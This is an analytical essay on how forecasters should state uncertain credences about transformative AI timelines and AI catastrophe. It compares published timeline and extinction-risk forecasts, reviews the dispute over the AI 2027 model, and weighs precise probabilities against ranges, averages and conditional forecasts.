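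AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* concludes that "numerically expressing uncertainty when talking to the public is fine". That is fair for a range given with an estimate, but a range alone did worse. In one experiment, some participants read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range of 17,000 to 215,000, and others saw only the range. Those who saw both trusted the figure about as much as people who saw no range, while those who saw only the range trusted it about half a point less. A forecaster who says "between 20% and 60%" and refuses to give a best guess is closer to the second case. Readers also may not register how wide a range is. When the researchers halved or doubled one, readers' sense of how uncertain the figure was didn't change significantly, though even the doubled range was within about 10% of the estimate.

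The best evidence on how people respond to uncertain predictions comes from Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons's *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), which reports 11 studies in which 4,806 participants judged advice about uncertain events. Participants preferred confident advisers to those who said they were "not sure", but they didn't mind advice given as a range of outcomes or a numerical probability. When they had to choose between two advisers, they more often chose the one whose advice was uncertain. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* mentions one exception: people disliked it when an otherwise confident adviser added "probably".

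Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice...*, report 12 studies with 17,615 participants on whether adding a confidence interval makes advice more persuasive. Most participants predicted sports results and then saw a statistical model's best guess, for example that two American football teams would score 45 points between them. Half also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. Participants could earn money for accuracy, and in most of the studies they chose whether to submit their own prediction or the model's. The interval made them about three percentage points more likely to choose the model's. The effect went in this direction in 11 of the 12 studies, though it was not always statistically significant.

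In one study, adding an interval made forecasts more persuasive, and the effect was no smaller for participants whose forecasts contained random errors that the researchers had deliberately added. An interval can therefore make a bad forecast more convincing. The intervals covered outcomes rather than probabilities, and each came with a best guess, so they resemble a timeline distribution with its median date more than a credal set.

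Readers also differ in how they judge confidence. Palmeira and Heath (2025) found in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* that people inclined to reflective thinking consider moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones. This difference disappears when the situation is highly certain, but the arrival of transformative AI is far from certain.

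## How forecasters should state credences about transformative AI and catastrophe

Published forecasts of advanced AI usually give a median date or a distribution over dates. Both are precise, however wide the distribution. Forecasters often give very different dates, but many of them are forecasting different events.

### What the timeline forecasts are about

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, became known in 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), three of its members, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, forecast when an Automated Coder will arrive. This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible.

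| Forecaster | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three distributions concern the same event under the same assumption, so they give three probabilities for one proposition. Lifland gives a 50% probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030, Halstead gives somewhat more, and Kokotajlo gives slightly less than 90%. A reader who trusts all three and has no basis for weighting them could adopt "50% to almost 90%" as a credal set.

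In November the group forecast a different event, the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). This is roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. All of them think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They also give a "35-65% chance" that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. This range may be the spread between several people's single probabilities rather than an imprecise credence.

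Other forecasts use other thresholds. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, had separate questions in July 2026 about "weakly general" AI and the first general AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people forecast, asked its expert panel in April and May 2026 about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports. The philosopher Toby Ord's forecast in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* is for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

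| Forecast | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Ord | Transformative AI | 2038 (80% interval: 3 to 100 years) |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
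| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AGI, assuming that it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines can take over every occupation | 2098 |

The medians from 2027 to 2098 are for different thresholds, so the range isn't a credal set for any single proposition. One person could hold most of these medians and still have a precise probability for every event by every date, if she thought the thresholds with later medians were harder to reach.

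The panel's date is also conditional, so it needs converting before it can be compared with the others. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median date if they do is 2050. A forecaster who accepts both numbers gives a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so her unconditional median is later than 2050.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists other things that people mean by "timelines", including the time until AI changes the physical world, until human decisions can no longer alter the outcome, until AI is visibly in charge, and until everyone is dead. A forecaster could expect any two of these to be years apart.

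Critics of Ord's definition objected that one part of it might be met without the others, and that people could argue for years about whether AI "could" take over. Ord agreed that the definition is vague but didn't want to replace it with something easier to verify, such as the date when AI can replace 99% of fully remote jobs, because forecasters would then worry about how hard the last 1% of jobs are and would still have to work out how that date relates to the deadline for making AI safe. His reply is reasonable for someone planning a career, but nobody can score a forecast of Ord's event until people agree that it has happened. A forecaster who wants both feedback and relevance therefore needs to forecast Ord's event and a more easily verified one, and estimate how the second bears on the first.

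### How far the numbers move

Two rows of the table report answers to nearly the same question from the same survey. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably take over every occupation too. Someone who gives the first a 50% chance by 2042 could hardly put the 50% date for the second at 2098. The survey report leaves this 56-year gap unexplained, though it suggests that differences in definition and phrasing may contribute. The gap is larger than most revisions forecasters make in response to evidence.

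The answers have also moved over time. The median forecast for machines doing every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a reason not to treat the panel's number as settled, but it doesn't show that 2050 is too late for AGI, because AI can do well on benchmarks before it can do the corresponding jobs.

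The AI Futures Project pushed its forecast dates back by about four years in December 2025, then brought them forward again within a year. The Japanese technology editor 一色, in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, gives the December model's central dates as May 2031 for an Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, and attributes the delay to physical limits such as power, data centres and chips. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027.

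A larger surprise came in November. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even on Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, their August model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

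Revisions of this size don't prove that anyone was irrational. A person with precise credences can expect new evidence to move them, as long as she can't predict the direction, and the group has moved both ways. METR's estimate is also rough, since METR wouldn't be surprised if the true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. But Mowshowitz thinks that people were making up for earlier failures to update, and that much of the evidence had been public for months. If he is right, the August medians were already out of date when the group published them.

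A precise forecaster could also have allowed for this surprise, so it isn't by itself a reason to prefer imprecise credences. Suppose she was 80% confident in the structure of the August model, which gave such a speed-up a 4% chance, and thought the chance would be 30% if that structure was wrong. Her total would have been 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.3 ≈ 9%. Failures like this are a reason to use wider distributions, which forecasters can do while keeping their credences precise.

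Past revisions are also evidence of how resilient a forecast is. Kokotajlo's median moved by more than a year between the winter and April, and by about half a year between April and August. A forecaster with that record could add, "I expect this date to move by six months or more before my next update". Some forecasters' numbers move even without new evidence. In the discussion of *q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), one forecaster said their medians lay between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then looked at their own numbers more closely, corrected the description, and remarked that their views "aren't that stable on reflection".

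When a reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should reduce its uncertainty about the date of an Automated Coder, it answered that the data should on average but easily might not. If progress looks slow, the probability spreads over more distant years and the distribution widens. So a forecaster can't promise that her distribution will narrow, and she may have learned something even if it widens.

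### The argument over *AI 2027*

The scenario came with a quantitative model of when AI would match the best human coders. A critic who writes as titotal examined the code in 2025 and objected to the model's structure more than to its numbers. The model extrapolated the length of coding task that AI can complete, and in some simulations this length grew "superexponentially", with each doubling taking less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months. Titotal found little empirical support for the curve and considered its exact form arbitrary.

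Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded several mistakes and paid titotal $500 for finding them. They agreed that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary and that ideally they would have included uncertainty over several curves. But they thought some acceleration was plausible, no better model was available, and publishing a flawed one at least let others see and criticise the reasoning. The updated version had medians of 2029 and 2030 but still gave a probability of about 25–40% that superhuman coders would arrive by the end of 2027.

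Two later checks on the scenario came out differently. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised that estimate to about 75%. In November the group calculated that, if METR is right, the speed-up due to AI is five months ahead of the scenario. The two checks compare different quantities, so both can be true. Neither tests whether titotal was right about the curve, because a forecast can be nearly accurate even if the reasoning behind it is wrong.

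Titotal recommended plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty. Lifland largely agreed about timelines but doubted that anyone could follow the advice without at least a vague idea of how likely each possibility is.

Lifland had argued that forecasting AGI is important and can't be done without intuitive estimates of several quantities, so forecasters should make such estimates and publish them. Anthony DiGiovanni raised a different objection to this, that intuitions are only as reliable as the process that produces them. Forecasters of AGI get little feedback on their forecasts, the event has no close precedent, and well-informed people still disagree. Success in forecasting tournaments shows that people can be accurate up to some degree of precision in some domains, but DiGiovanni saw no reason to assume the same degree here.

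One forecaster answered that this was a general argument against having probabilities for unprecedented events, but that precedent is a matter of degree and people have done reasonably well as their questions became less familiar. DiGiovanni accepted that precedent is a matter of degree and proposed wider intervals for less precedented events. Under his procedure, a forecaster who wavers between 40 and 50 for some quantity and can find no reason to prefer either should keep both, along with everything in between. If she has reason to think that a median of 2060 for AGI is too late, she should exclude it.

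The August forecast lets us try this out. Lifland and colleagues describe a simple model with three inputs: how much AI now speeds up coding, how fast the gain is growing, and the speed-up that would count as an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's medians are a present speed of 2 times normal, a gain (the speed minus 1) that doubles every five months, and a target of 20 times. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. The group cites other evidence for the first two inputs, and the same calculation then gives other dates:

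| Present speed-up | Doubling time of the gain | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (average in a survey of Anthropic's staff) | 3.5 months | May 2027 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo's median) | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2 (top of METR's measured range) | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04 (bottom of METR's measured range) | 5 months | April 2030 |

Kokotajlo has reasons for choosing 2. Anthropic's employees probably overestimate the speed-up, and METR believes its study underestimated it, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Those reasons rule out the extremes in the table but don't favor 2 over 1.7 or 2.5. A precise forecaster assigns weights to the remaining values, whereas a forecaster following DiGiovanni's procedure would keep all of those values and report a range of medians, perhaps from late 2027 to late 2028.

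Lifland agreed that nobody can estimate these quantities very precisely, but didn't think this affected the value of the work. DiGiovanni then asked whether Lifland accepted imprecise probabilities in principle and reported exact distributions only as illustrations, which could mislead readers. The question is fair, because readers can't tell from a published curve whether its author would defend it over a similar one or simply had to draw one.

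A different forecaster made the strongest case for the other side. He thought that any interval wide enough to include every plausible belief would run from nearly 0 to nearly 1 and so give no guidance. He also thought that acting on best estimates, with allowances for model error and for actions that could backfire badly, leads to better results. The first point is the problem of inertia again, and it applies to DiGiovanni's procedure unless intuition can rule out many of those beliefs. DiGiovanni does let intuition rule out a median of 2060, but only because he has studied the field and made what he considers conservative projections, so his interval also depends on judgement. The second point is hard to test because comparing expected utilities requires assuming one side's probabilities.

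### Forecasts of catastrophe

Estimates of catastrophe differ even more in what they measure. Portfolio reports that researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave a mean probability of 18.3% and a median of 10% to future AI progress causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes an MIT-led study in which 272 experts considered 24 kinds of risk. They judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, defined as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. An earlier tournament by the Forecasting Research Institute produced an estimate of about 3% for extinction from AI this century. The 3% and "more than 10%" figures are compatible because a $100 billion loss is far more likely than extinction.

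The median of 10% is also less reliable than it looks. When AI Impacts combined three versions of its question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%. If two in every hundred had answered 5% instead of 10%, the median would have fallen below 10%. The median in the previous year's survey was 5%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small change of opinion can double the median. The mean depends more on the quarter of respondents who gave 25% or more. Only about a tenth of the people invited responded, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented.

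Some individual statements are imprecise if we take them literally. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the Google DeepMind researcher Neel Nanda puts the chance of human extinction at no less than 10%, which gives a lower probability but no upper one. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the risk to a coin toss. This sounds precise, but it may be just as rough if he means "about half".

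Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "seems not an unreasonable estimate". IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans and Explain* (2026) also quotes him as saying that "nobody knows how to estimate it". The two remarks are easier to reconcile if 10% is one of several estimates a reasonable person might give than if it is his best guess, which is how news reports usually present it.

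The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. A government can defend a probability to its citizens if the probability comes from the record of similar events or from a well-tested theory. Extinction from AI has neither, so forecasters have only personal judgement, and nobody can demonstrate skill at judging such rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible.

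In credal-set terms, this advice suits someone whose lower probability is 0, so the permissive rules never require her to pay for a precaution with no other benefits. Narayanan and Kapoor go further than those rules, which would also permit her to pay, and their argument gives no reason to prefer the bottom of the range to the top. Ord gives the example of a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because experts also consider that outcome credible. But that mayor has a well-founded estimate, which a government dealing with AI lacks. The government is more like a mayor who still has to decide whether to plan an evacuation when his geologists give estimates anywhere from 0 to 20% and can't explain the difference.

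### Averages and envelopes

An invented example shows what a decision-maker gains and loses by averaging. Three forecasters give probabilities of 0.10, 0.35 and 0.70 for the same catastrophe. Their average is 0.38, and the envelope (the range from the lowest to the highest) is [0.10, 0.70]. A precaution lowers utility by 20 units and would prevent a loss of 100, so it is worth taking if the probability is above 0.2. The second and third rows of the table each change one forecast.

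| Forecasts | Average | Acting on the average | Envelope with permissive rules | Envelope with Γ-maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.35, 0.70 | 0.38 | Take it | Either choice | Take it |
| 0.10, 0.35, 0.12 | 0.19 | Skip it | Either choice | Take it |
| 0.25, 0.35, 0.70 | 0.43 | Take it | Take it | Take it |

With the original forecasts, averaging requires a precaution that the permissive rules leave optional. Γ-maximin also requires it at this threshold, but the two rules disagree at some others. For example, if the precaution cost 50, only Γ-maximin would require it.

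The average depends on which forecasters are included. If six more joined and all said 0.10, it would fall to 0.19 and the decision would change, while the envelope would stay the same. That stability is appropriate if the newcomers only read the first forecaster's report, but it means discarding evidence if each of them studied the question independently. A single outlier can also widen the envelope. Among the 1,489 respondents to AI Impacts' question, one answer of 0% and one of 100% would be enough to make it useless. One can trim the extremes, but deciding how much to trim is itself a judgement about weights.

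Averaging also requires a choice of method. Averaging the probabilities in the three original forecasts gives 0.38, while averaging the logarithms of the odds gives 0.34. Both are above a threshold of 0.2, so the choice makes no difference there. In AI Impacts' survey, the mean is 18.3% and the median is 10%, so the choice between them affects whether a precaution with a threshold of 15% is worth taking.

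Neither method can combine forecasts of different events. Averaging 3% for extinction this century with 18.3% for extinction or lasting disempowerment at any time gives a number that doesn't estimate the probability of either event.

### Six uncertain steps

Forecasters often break a catastrophe into steps that must all happen. A second invented example has six steps, each with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8 given that the earlier steps have happened. If each probability can take any value in its range regardless of the others, the probability of the catastrophe lies between 0.6⁶ ≈ 0.05 and 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26. A forecaster who used 0.7 for each step would report 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12.

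At a threshold of 0.2, she would skip the precaution. The permissive rules would allow either choice, and Γ-maximin would require her to take the precaution. The upper end of her range is more than five times the lower end, although no single step seemed very uncertain.

Someone with a precise credence may also be unsure of each step, but her errors partly cancel out. Suppose she spreads her weight evenly over [0.6, 0.8] for each of the six steps and treats them as unrelated. Some steps will probably turn out more likely than 0.7 and others less likely, so most of her weight falls on products between about 0.09 and 0.15, with an average of 0.12. If she instead assumes that the same error affects all six, because she is generally too optimistic or too pessimistic, the average rises only to 0.13. The interval makes no allowance for errors cancelling, because a credal set includes the member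 with 0.6 at every step and gives it no less weight than the others.

The range [0.05, 0.26] is right only if the forecaster can't rule out the extreme combinations. She may believe that exactly three of the steps have probability 0.8 and three have 0.6, without knowing which. Every member of her set then gives 0.8³ × 0.6³ = 0.11, so she has a precise credence in catastrophe despite a range for every step. Before multiplying end points, she should ask whether she would accept 0.8 for all six steps together. If not, she has an opinion about the whole chain that the separate ranges leave out.

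### Choosing a format

Several formats are available, and each is good for different purposes:

| Format | Scoring | Combining with other forecasts | Decisions | What it reveals about the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One probability | Any proper score works | Easy to average | Ready for expected utility | Nothing |
| One probability with its resilience | The probability as above; later revisions test the resilience | Easy to average, perhaps with more weight on stable forecasts | Also helps to decide whether to investigate first | How far the number may move |
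| Distribution over dates | A score for each date that passes | Easy if the event is the same | Readers can pick the date that matters to them | How uncertain the date is, but not how firm the curve is |
| Interval of probabilities | No strictly proper score unless the decision-maker reveals her rule | Envelopes, which only widen | Needs a further rule | Which comparisons the forecaster won't make |
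| Conditional forecast | Possible only if the condition comes true | Needs the same condition | Lets readers compare policies | Separates views about technology from views about politics |

Forecasters should use conditional forecasts more often. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance of happening in 2027 if nobody slows development and a 10% chance if somebody does, and she thinks a slowdown has a 30% chance. Her overall probability is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 45%. An investor may want the 45%, but a government considering a slowdown needs the two conditional probabilities. The AI Futures Project already states its dates on the assumption that nobody slows down. If companies do slow down, nobody will be able to score its forecast, because a missed date won't show that the forecast was wrong.

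A distribution with a statement of resilience seems the best default for forecasting the date of transformative AI. Indicators of progress arrive every few months, so forecasters get some feedback, and their revisions show how stable their numbers are. A median alone leaves out too much. Kokotajlo's distribution for AI that matches top experts at almost every cognitive task, as Ord reproduces it, had its median in 2030 but also gave a 10% chance to arrival within a year and another 10% to a wait of more than 25 years. Ord fears that most people would hear "4 years" as "between 3 and 5 years". He suggests telling policymakers that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. Others in the same discussion proposed giving three or five percentiles.

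For catastrophe, the case for an interval is stronger. The event has no precedent, intermediate results provide less evidence about it, and a forecaster may be unable to justify 12% over 20%. If she has a best guess, she should give it with the interval, since readers trust a range more when it comes with an estimate and some will need a single number for a calculation. If she has none, making one up would misreport her beliefs. She should also say what the interval represents. If it is the spread of opinion among her colleagues, argument may narrow it. If it is her prediction of her own credence next year, the reader may do well to wait. If it is a credal set, the reader has to choose a decision rule.

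A forecast in any format needs to state the event, the deadline and the assumptions. A complete one might read: "I think there is a 40% chance that a named panel will declare by the end of 2035 that transformative AI has arrived. I expect another month's work to move that estimate up or down by ten points. If transformative AI does arrive by then and nobody has slowed development, my probability that AI kills more than a million people by 2040 is between 5% and 26%, and I have no best guess within that range."
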